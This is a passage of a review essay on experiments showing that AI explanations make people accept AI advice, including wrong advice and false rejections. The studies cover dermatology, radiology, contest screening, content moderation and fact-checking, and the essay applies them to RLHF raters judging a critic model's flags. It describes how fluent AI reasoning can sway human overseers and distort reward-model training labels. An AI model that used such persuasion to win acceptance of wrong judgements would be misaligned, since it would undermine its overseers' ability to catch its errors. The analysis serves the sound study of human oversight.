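The last two rows are calculated from the averages in the paper. With narratives, the judges caught only half as many unreliable predictions, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as a reduced ability to flag them. But the judges also accepted more of the sound forecasts, and d′ hardly changed, so the narratives mainly lowered the criterion for accepting a forecast. The narratives had described the distorted figures as if they were normal. Pointing out the strange inputs might well have had the opposite effect.

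### Lay people, family doctors and radiologists

Readers' prior knowledge should affect whether they can use reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each member of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI system was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

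Correct AI advice raised lay people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 13.4 with a written one. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 with a written one. Heat maps and similar images had effects between those of no explanation and a written one. The task had only two answers, so written explanations evidently made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

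Overall, the written explanations still helped more than the plain prediction, with a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8, because the AI system was usually right. Compared with the plain prediction, they added 4.8 points when the advice was correct and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, explanations would do worse than a plain prediction once the AI system was right less than about 58% of the time. A critic that raises many false flags could easily fall below such a threshold, although there is no reason to think that the exact figure for skin images also applies to flags.

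Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation's quality. When the AI system was right, the written explanations had their clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images where the dermatologists rated the quality low. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case the AI system mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so a lay reader could see something roughly like the description in the picture and feel that the diagnosis had been confirmed.

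The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But their accuracy had little room to fall, because without the AI system their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI system's wrong one would have followed the advice without any change in accuracy.

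Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. They counted someone as deferential if that person was right only on cases where the AI system was right, and more students than physicians met this definition. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the count has a similar weakness, because someone who ignores wrong advice and then makes a different mistake also counts as deferential. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the students' weaker diagnostic skill.

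Some medical training does not stop explanations from misleading people when the AI is wrong. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, the same pattern as in the general public.

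The physicians did not gain accuracy from written explanations either. Their first diagnosis improved by 17.7 points with explained advice and 25.8 with the plain prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence did track their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they had no AI system. That could help a rater who can pass uncertain cases to a colleague.

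Specialists may benefit more from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Better advice may explain part of this difference, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, but this also removed the cases where the advice had made the most difference.

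Spitzer and colleagues believe the radiologists used the reasoning to check the diagnosis. Their breakdown of the results only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time without it, so the reasoning did not make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. But when the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 91% if it did not. If they had been checking the steps closely, the errors should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis. Radiologists did much worse with another format, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. They followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

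### Right advice with a wrong reason

Correct AI advice can do harm when the explanation attached to it is wrong. In an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct advice taught people faulty ways of reasoning about the task, and afterwards they were worse at doing it themselves. The explanations also lowered the joint performance of the people and the AI system while they were still working together. Accepting correct advice normally counts as a success even if the reason given for it is false, so that way of scoring can miss these effects.

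The same could happen with flags. Suppose a critic correctly reports that changing one of the lists in `[[]] * n` changes all of them, but wrongly says this is because lists inside another list always share their contents. The rater accepts a true flag and H goes up. Later the rater sees `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates separate lists, and rejects it as broken. An experiment that scores each flag separately would miss this, and raters who read critiques all day have many chances to learn from bad ones.

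### Why reasons might persuade

A common proposal is that people take fluent writing as a sign of truth. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) summarises earlier research on persuasion as showing that people who cannot easily verify an explanation tend to judge it by its coherence, fluency and source. The skin study fits this, since text swayed lay people more than heat maps did, but text also contains claims that a heat map lacks. Marusich and colleagues varied the style and found that more rhetoric did not lead to more agreement, but even their neutral explanations were fluent. A proper test would compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same content, which none of these experiments did.

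Xu and colleagues also suggest that a complete story gives non-experts an "illusion of understanding". The students who became more confident but no more accurate on the visual puzzles may be an example. But on the LSAT questions, the explanations students said they understood best also helped them most, so a feeling of understanding is not always an illusion. To test this account, researchers would need to compare how well people think they understand the advice with how well they actually do.

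Reading a reason also takes less effort than working out the answer, and people may check an explanation only when that is easy. In descriptions collected by Bansal and colleagues, 42% of participants who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI system's reasoning. On the LSAT, where checking takes longest, only 2% said this. Haduong and Smith came closer to testing the role of effort experimentally by paying some bonuses only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Under this time pressure, people who saw explanations became worse at both adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice. This is what we would expect if using explanations well takes effort, although hurrying can also harm judgement in other ways.

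Whether people see the advice before making their own judgment may also matter. Bansal and colleagues worried that people who see a recommendation first never form an independent view, which is known as anchoring. Xu and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. Raters usually see a critic's flag before they have looked for that flaw themselves, so if anchoring does strengthen the effect of written reasons, they are exposed to it by default.

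## Do reasons make evaluators too ready to reject good work?

Written reasons seem to make evaluators more willing to reject work, including some that experts would have kept. Most of the evidence comes from one field experiment in which an AI system recommended which contest entries to reject. That experiment resembles flagging more closely than the studies of explained answers do.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

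MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs contests for technology that addresses social problems. Its staff normally discard about half of the entries before outside judges read the rest. In 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, turned this first screening into an experiment. They randomly chose 48 of the 531 submissions to a health care contest and had 228 people screen them, producing 3,002 decisions. The screeners were 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students or recent graduates.

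A submission had to meet all five criteria to pass. Solve's screeners regarded three as objective: the project has at least a prototype, it addresses the contest's question, and it depends on technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: the application is complete and intelligible, and it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 judged each criterion separately, with instructions to pass only submissions that clearly met it. Overall, it passed only 20 of the 48 submissions.

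Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, and with the same recommendations plus written reasons. The recommendations without reasons resembled bare flags, such as "this is not yet a prototype".

| | No AI | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
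| Agreement when GPT-4 said reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Agreement with rejections on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement with rejections on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The bare recommendation raised agreement with rejections by 22 percentage points, and adding reasons raised it by five more. Screeners overrode 40% of the bare rejections and 35% of the explained ones. That difference came entirely from rejections on subjective grounds, where reasons added about 12 points (p = 0.006). On objective grounds, the two AI conditions did not differ significantly.

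This looks like persuasion. A screener can check the application for a prototype, and needs only a bare recommendation to know what to look for. The screener can't settle whether the application deserves a reviewer's time just by looking in it, so an argument has more influence on that judgment. But agreement on objective grounds was already 82%, leaving less room for reasons to raise it, and an argument about quality may point to a real weakness the screener had missed.

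Time may also matter. The reasons were around 200 words per criterion, or about 1,000 per submission, and the screen showed a two-and-a-half-minute countdown. Screeners took about as long with the reasons as without them. Anyone who read the reasons in full must have had little time left for the submission itself, so the results may partly reflect screeners reading an argument instead of checking it.

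Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and conclude that screeners who engaged more deeply were more likely to override explained rejections on objective grounds. Their regression supports a weaker claim. Unaided screeners who clicked more rejected more of these submissions, while among screeners given reasons the link was much weaker but still pointed towards rejection.

AI advice to reject influenced experts and non-experts to a similar degree, so expertise gave no clear protection. In an interview in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said experts examined the suggestions more critically, apparently looking for proof, but then agreed with the AI system most of the time.

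### Did the extra rejections fall on the right submissions?

More agreement with GPT-4 would be an improvement if GPT-4 was right. To find out, Lane and colleagues had Solve's judges rate the 48 submissions on four qualities, with typical scores between 3 and 4. If screening works, the submissions that people pass should score higher than those they reject. The paper's regression implies these gaps in score:

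| | No AI | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the contest | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap on every quality. Bare recommendations widened it more than explained ones on three of the four, but the differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. Evaluators complied more when given reasons, but there is no sign that they selected better.

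Later versions of the study keep that conclusion but differ on whether recommendations with reasons improve decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not reasons were given. They also mention signs that reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional submissions with high potential. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version finds that bare recommendations improved decision quality and explained ones did not. A switch from judges' ratings to an expert panel's verdicts as the measure of quality could explain the difference, but that is a guess.

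The 2026 version also addresses wrong rejections. Wright reports that reasons "substantially" increased the number of submissions that people rejected but the panel would have advanced, but gives no rates. Screeners also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly going against the AI system. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, adds that reasons reduced the opposite error, passing submissions that the panel would have rejected. If that is right, people accepted more of the advice to reject, both correct and wrong, so their criterion for accepting such advice fell. Without the rates, nobody can calculate whether d′ also changed.

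In these results, a rejection counts as wrong if it conflicts with the verdict of a panel, which according to Okoone consisted of four experts. On the subjective criteria, four other experts might well have decided differently, just as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about the significance of a criticism. Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, but unaided screeners rejected only 32%. If the panel was lenient, stricter screeners would look wrong even where Solve might have been satisfied with their rejections. The panel also couldn't determine which projects would have succeeded.

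The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of decisions. GPT-4 rejected 28 submissions, 17 of them on subjective grounds, and about 21 people judged each submission under each condition. If GPT-4 happened to argue very convincingly against two or three good projects, those projects could account for much of the rise in wrong rejections.

### Planted errors in reports of illegal posts

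Content moderation has a similar problem, because user reports are a kind of flag and a platform that accepts too many of them removes too much content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content with a substantiated explanation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help 450 people write such reports.

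Participants saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, ten harmless and two illegal under German criminal law, and had to pick the legal provision that an illegal post broke. One group had no AI help. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In the two AI groups, the help was correct for one illegal post and contained a planted error for the other. The error took one of three forms:

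- A near miss was a closely related but wrong provision, such as the one on incitement to crime for a post that was hate speech.
- An overbroad error was a related provision that covered too much.
- An out-of-scope error was a provision with no bearing on the post.

When the AI system was wrong, people who saw a single explained suggestion chose the right provision less often than people who saw arguments on both sides, and their wrong choices were further from the right one. The difference was largest for near misses and overbroad errors, which makes sense because a provision about something else entirely is easier to dismiss. But this difference is between the two formats and does not show which errors did the most harm overall. Explained suggestions also did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their own reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people with no AI help.

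Sekwenz and colleagues expected overbroad errors to lead to over-removal, and arguments on both sides to reduce it. Their design can test only a limited form of this, because the planted errors concerned illegal posts, so a participant misled by one reported an illegal post under the wrong law. An experiment on whether reasons make people reject lawful posts would need AI advice that wrongly calls such posts illegal. It would also need a group that sees the AI's suggestion without the reasons, to separate their effect from that of the suggestion itself.

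### Why advice to reject may be different

At MIT Solve, AI advice shifted decisions more when it was to reject than when it was to pass, partly because unaided screeners disagreed more often with GPT-4's rejections. They already agreed with 78% of its passes, so agreement could rise by at most 22 points, and the recommendation alone produced nearly half of that rise. For rejections, agreement could rise by 62 points, and the recommendation alone produced just over a third of that. Measured this way, people were, if anything, less ready to follow advice to reject. Other measures lead to different conclusions, so the raw difference is weak evidence about whether people are especially ready to follow advice to reject.

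The effect of adding reasons is harder to explain this way. Reasons didn't increase agreement with recommendations to pass, although 12% of decisions still went against those recommendations, so agreement had room to rise. They increased agreement with recommendations to reject by five points. The comparison isn't clean, though, because GPT-4's instructions made it stricter than the screeners, and it wrote different arguments for different submissions. In a cleaner experiment, some people would see a recommendation to pass a submission and others would see a recommendation to reject it, with equally good arguments for both.

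There is a logical asymmetry that does not depend on psychology. Where one defect is enough to condemn a piece of work, a rater who approves it must reject every flag, while a rater who rejects it need accept only one. Errors on individual flags then add up. Take the acceptance rates from the 100-flag example, and suppose that each piece of work draws three flags, all false if the work is good and all true if it is bad. If raters judge each flag independently, the chance that they reject the work is 1 − (1 − F)³ for good work and 1 − (1 − H)³ for bad work:

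| | Bare | With prose | With a runnable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work rejected | 78% | 94% | 27% |
| Bad work rejected | 97% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Written reasons make raters reject bad work less than three percentage points more often, and good work about 15 points more often. Raters were already catching nearly all the bad work because they had three chances, so the effect of accepting more flags is almost entirely to reject more good work. The actual effect should be smaller, because real flags on the same work are probably not independent and a sensible rater would not reject a program over a nitpick. A critic that always flags something will still cause this problem unless raters dismiss false flags very reliably.

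*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) gives some indirect support. It tested language models on deciding which research papers belonged in a literature review. When the researchers computed the verdict from the models' judgements on separate criteria, instead of asking for one overall decision, the share of relevant papers that the models kept fell from 41% to 38%. The models wrongly excluded about ten more papers on average, and precision, the share of kept papers that were relevant, did not improve. This is probably because one misjudged criterion could now exclude a paper that the models would have kept in an overall decision. People may be more or less likely than these models to accept a paper despite a failed criterion.

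The psychological explanations are more speculative. Okoone says that the researchers link the tendency to reject with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, but reports no measurement of that bias in the screeners. Screeners may also find rejection easier to defend when the evidence is thin, and a written argument gives them a defence they can use. In their 2025 version, Lane and colleagues report that persuasive reasons, and consistency between the reasons for different criteria, drove agreement with the AI system. Coherence could therefore plausibly explain why screeners follow the AI in general, but it doesn't explain why coherence would have more effect when the AI recommends rejection.

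### When a wrong rejection becomes a training label

At MIT Solve, a wrong rejection denies one applicant a chance. In RLHF, it becomes training data for the reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers. Suppose a rater compares a correct program with a slightly broken one, and a critic falsely flags the correct one. If the rater believes the flag and prefers the broken program, the label trains the reward model to score the correct program below the broken one. The critic has then caused an error that would not otherwise have occurred. Dismissing a true flag is less damaging in this respect, because the label is no worse than it would have been without the critic.

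How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. If false flags fell at random on good and bad answers, they would weaken the training signal without reversing it, as long as most labels stayed right. When evaluators compare two answers, false flags on both may cancel out. But a critic that misunderstands a particular construction will raise the same false flag whenever that construction appears.

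The usual model of preferences in RLHF makes the danger easy to see. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the second model learns a difference in score of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where r is the score and ln is the natural logarithm. Let A be correct code with an unusual construction that always draws the same false flag, and let B be a worse alternative that draws none. Raters prefer A unless they believe the flag. With bare flags, 40% believe it, so p is 60% and A scores 0.41 higher. With prose, 60% believe it, p is 40%, and A scores 0.41 lower. The raters' d′ is 0.78 in both cases. A change that only made them more lenient towards flags has reversed what the model learns about this kind of code. With a runnable test, 10% believe the flag and A scores 2.2 higher.

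A chatbot trained on the reversed scores would learn to avoid the construction, or to prevent the criticism by adding needless code, such as a special check for n = 0 in the function that makes lists. Developers would have trouble noticing, because nobody runs a good program that raters have wrongly rejected, whereas somebody may eventually run a buggy program they approved and see it fail.

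## Do raters judge better from evidence than from reasoning?

Raters seem less likely to accept an AI system's mistakes when they see only the evidence it found than when they also see its reasoning and verdict. It is less certain that evidence makes them more accurate overall, and practice may remove the benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment, in which Google DeepMind researchers built an AI fact-checker and showed different parts of its output to different raters.

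### A fact-checker in layers

The raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people with special training in fact-checking had already labelled every sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated their majority verdict as the truth.

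The fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. Its output had five layers:

- Search results: the queries, with a link and a short extract for each page.
- Quotations: the most relevant passages from those extracts, usually a couple of sentences each, which a program had confirmed were word for word.
- Reasoning: a short argument about whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotations by number.
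- Judgement: a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- Confidence: a percentage showing how often the fact-checker reached the same verdict when it repeated the whole process.

The quotations are checkable evidence, and the reasoning is a written reason. A judgement of "inaccurate" on its own is a bare flag, but the paper does not separate results for these flags from results for judgements of "accurate", which are endorsements. It therefore bears on flags more directly than most studies of AI advice do, but its evidence is still indirect.

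Over all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%, so raters could have improved just by agreeing with it, a problem Bansal and colleagues had pointed out in earlier studies. The main comparison avoids this by using only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, less often than unaided raters.

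Each person took part online in only one of ten groups, which averaged 72 people. One group worked without the fact-checker, eight saw different combinations of layers, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone, including the unaided group, could search the web, so the experiment compares evidence that an AI system has gathered with evidence that people find for themselves. It provides little information about people who have no evidence at all.

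### What each layer did

Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time on the 280 sentences. (A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown below.) Raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help.

| Shown to raters | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | d′ | c |
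|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% and the last two columns follow from the paper's averages. For d′ and c, accepting the AI system's judgement means reaching the same verdict, whether or not the rater saw it. (This is slightly rough, because raters who said they could not assess a sentence counted as wrong.)

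The quotations worked as the checking hypothesis predicts. Raters were right more often when the fact-checker was right, and they did no worse when it was wrong. Their d′ rose and their criterion moved only a little. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and judgement made raters more accurate when it was right, but they also agreed with about 55% of its wrong judgements, up from 36% with the evidence alone. Most of that change was in the criterion, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts.

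Raters who saw the search results without the quotations were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than those with no help. The quotations all came from the search results, so they contained no information that this group lacked. The fact-checker may have helped by picking out the passages worth reading, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The overall gain from quotations has a p-value of 0.023, but with nine kinds of help tested against the same baseline, chance alone could produce at least one result that strong up to about one time in five. Quotations also did not significantly beat the display with reasoning and judgement on overall accuracy. There is much stronger evidence that this display did harm when the fact-checker was wrong. In those cases, raters who saw its reasoning and judgement did far worse than unaided raters, with a p-value below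 0.001.

It is harder to say which layer misled people. Jain and colleagues found no significant over-reliance when raters saw the judgement alone or the reasoning without the judgement, and concluded that a judgement misleads when something else accompanies it. But at least one of these displays lowered accuracy on wrong judgements almost as much as showing the judgement with confidence did, though only the drop with confidence was statistically significant. A safer reading is that a judgement or an argument alone may mislead people slightly, and that the two together mislead them a lot.

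It is also unclear what "no harm" means for the quotations. The paper sorts sentences by whether the fact-checker's final judgement was wrong, but a fact-checker can reach a wrong judgement from good quotations. In those cases, a rater who sees only the quotations sees nothing faulty. The experiment does not test the effect of misleading quotations, which a critic could produce by picking only the passages that support a false flag.

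The better display also depends on how often the AI system is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same for other sets of sentences, the fuller display would become better than quotations once the fact-checker was right about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the fuller displays beat quotations on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. However, once the fact-checker was right about 76% of the time, its own verdicts would be more accurate than those of raters who saw the fuller display. On these figures, the fuller display would be the best option only when the fact-checker was right between about 74% and 76% of the time.

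### Bonuses and practice

To test whether raters follow bad reasoning because they don't care enough to check it, Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But it did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the reasoning and judgement, who still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus. Lack of motivation therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least if a bonus of this size is enough to overcome it.

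The bonus also narrowed the advantage of the quotations. Raters with a bonus were right 72.4% of the time with quotations and 68.9% without them, a difference that was no longer significant. This may be noise around a modest effect, but it fits what happened when raters became more practised.

In a later wave, which everyone from the earlier experiments could join, 264 people judged sentences with the help of quotations. The researchers then used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and the raters' majority vote elsewhere. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% for the same combination with unaided raters.

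The unaided raters' votes came from the first wave, when they had less experience, which weakens the comparison with them. A final wave tested experienced raters with and without help. In that wave, the combination with unaided raters was right on 90.3% of sentences and the combination with quotations on 90.5%. Much of the two-point advantage in the earlier wave could therefore have come from practice.

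The individual results from the final wave point the same way. On the 280 difficult sentences:

| | Less practised raters | Practised raters |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | no significant difference from no help |
| All five layers | no significant difference from no help | 70.0% |

Practised raters without any help did about as well as less practised raters had with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display now lowered accuracy by about four points (p = 0.004). The display with reasoning and judgement but no confidence score did no significant harm overall.

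Practised raters may have learned to find for themselves what the quotations used to give them. But Jain and colleagues did not follow individuals over time, and the same people could take part in several groups in the final wave, so the experiment cannot show what they had learned. *Althea* (2026), another fact-checking study, compared AI help with leaving people to search for themselves, and tested them again ten days later. People with AI help improved most at first, but only those who had searched unaided kept their improvement. If the same holds for raters, a team that relies on an assistant from the start may never learn to work without it.

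All of this concerns checking facts that anyone can look up. Raters who have checked many sentences know how to search for the facts in the next one, but experienced raters still need to understand an unfamiliar software library to judge code that uses it. Practice might therefore be a weaker substitute for evidence when raters review code.

### The trade between speed and accuracy

In the Google DeepMind experiment, every kind of help slowed raters down, and the displays with quotations slowed them considerably. Part of the gain from quotations may have come from the extra time raters spent on each sentence. But time cannot explain the whole gain, because raters who saw only the search results took the longest and gained almost nothing.

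An older experiment shows the trade more clearly. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to decide whether claims about topics in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims with the aim of fooling whoever checked them. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and belonged to one of five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The others saw one of the following:

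- Ten passages from Wikipedia that a search system had retrieved, nearly 1,900 words in all.
- A short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false, based on the same ten passages.
- Both the passages and the explanation.
- Two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. People judged 59% correctly with only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The last two averages are similar, but they again combine opposite results.

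| Shown with the claim | Minutes per claim | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2.53 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 1.01 | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

The explanation saved a minute and a half per claim without lowering average accuracy, so a person could judge about 59 claims an hour instead of 24. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less than 49% of the time, the accuracy of people who saw only the claim.

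Whether the time saved is worth it depends on what the judgements are for. Suppose a team uses that time to have three people read each explanation and takes a majority vote. If the three judged independently, with the accuracies in the table, their vote would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 73% for one person reading the passages, and the total time would be only slightly longer. However, the three would correct only 28% of ChatGPT's mistakes, compared with 54% for the single reader. Adding voters would lower that share further, because most readers of a wrong explanation accept it, and a very large group would reproduce ChatGPT's verdicts. Voting among people who read the passages does not have this problem, because slightly more than half of them were right even where ChatGPT was wrong. The figures would differ in practice because real claims vary in difficulty, but voting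 would still not remove errors that raters share with the AI system.

That matters most when people's job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. A team that only wants a high average score could use ChatGPT's verdicts directly and get 78% without using any human time.

The group that saw only the explanation had little to check it against. Among those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in the explanations reduced this effect. Raters can't rely much on spotting contradictions, though, because newer models probably contradict themselves less often even when they are wrong.

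People who saw both the passages and the explanation were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. They took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they evidently did some reading, and many said they had based their verdicts on the passages. If agreeing with ChatGPT counts as acceptance, their d′ was about 0.95, compared with 0.91 for people who saw only the passages, and their c was −0.65, compared with −0.35. Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have made people more willing to agree with ChatGPT, but no better at telling when it was right. With 16 people in each group, this would be weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appeared when Google DeepMind's raters saw reasoning and a judgement in addition to quotations.

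The passages also had drawbacks. The ten passages included all the sentences needed to settle a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people did worse when something was missing. People who read passages were also more confident than people who read explanations, even when they were wrong, perhaps because they assumed that ten passages must contain the answer.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* repeats the comparison with a newer model and shorter texts. The 162 participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of these details wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

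| Shown with the answer | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

The acceptance rates are calculated from the paper's averages. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant. Reading three paragraphs took under eight seconds longer than reading an explanation, and people accepted about a third as many errors with the paragraphs.

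This is a much better tradeoff than the extra minute and a half in the 2023 experiment, but it doesn't show that the paragraphs helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The rates give a d′ of about 1.9 with paragraphs and 1.8 with explanations, practically no difference. The group with explanations also had a direct hint, because some explanations of wrong answers said that the answer was wrong, although the researchers had asked the model to justify it. The groups differed most clearly in leniency. People with explanations accepted almost everything, while people with paragraphs were slightly too strict and rejected 16% of the right answers.

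The strictness probably has to do with missing context. When an answer was a list or a summary, three paragraphs might not cover all of it, and some participants may have rejected whatever they could not confirm. For these answers, participants were significantly more accurate with the whole article than with the explanation, and their accuracy with the paragraphs fell in between. For simple answers, such as a location, the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Similarly, if a critic supports a true flag with too short a quotation, the rater could dismiss a real flaw because the evidence is incomplete.

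### An experiment in which explanations did no harm

The main opposing result comes from *Show me the evidence*. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents in the same window, which avoids the problem of people not opening links. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. The system was right on half of the claims, and participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research.

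| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant, and d′ works out to about 1.0 in each. So the explanations neither misled people much nor helped them choose.

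The researchers think that access to the evidence protected people. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Some said they had noticed mistakes by comparing an explanation with the document it cited. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But the explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

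But access to evidence is probably not enough to explain the result. Google DeepMind's raters had the quotations on the same screen as the reasoning, and they still accepted about 55% of the wrong judgements. Participants in the 2023 experiment who saw both passages and explanations also had the evidence in front of them. Everyone in *Show me the evidence* had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. Sun, one of the study's authors, acknowledges in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that the design does not isolate the effect of each type of explanation, and that easy access to evidence may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

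A more important difference may be the comparison group. In *Show me the evidence*, people without an explanation still saw the AI system's verdict and certainty, whereas the comparison group at Google DeepMind saw nothing from the AI system. If seeing a verdict with a percentage already makes people over-rely on it, adding an explanation can do less further harm. The Google DeepMind results allow a fairer comparison. The regression implies that, when the fact-checker was wrong, raters were right about 53% of the time if they saw its judgement and confidence, and about 46% if they saw all five layers. That seven-point gap is less than half the gap between unaided raters and those who saw everything. On this comparison the two experiments hardly conflict, because the gap is not far from the four-point rise in the use of wrong verdicts in *Show me the evidence*, which was too small for a study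 of that size to detect reliably.

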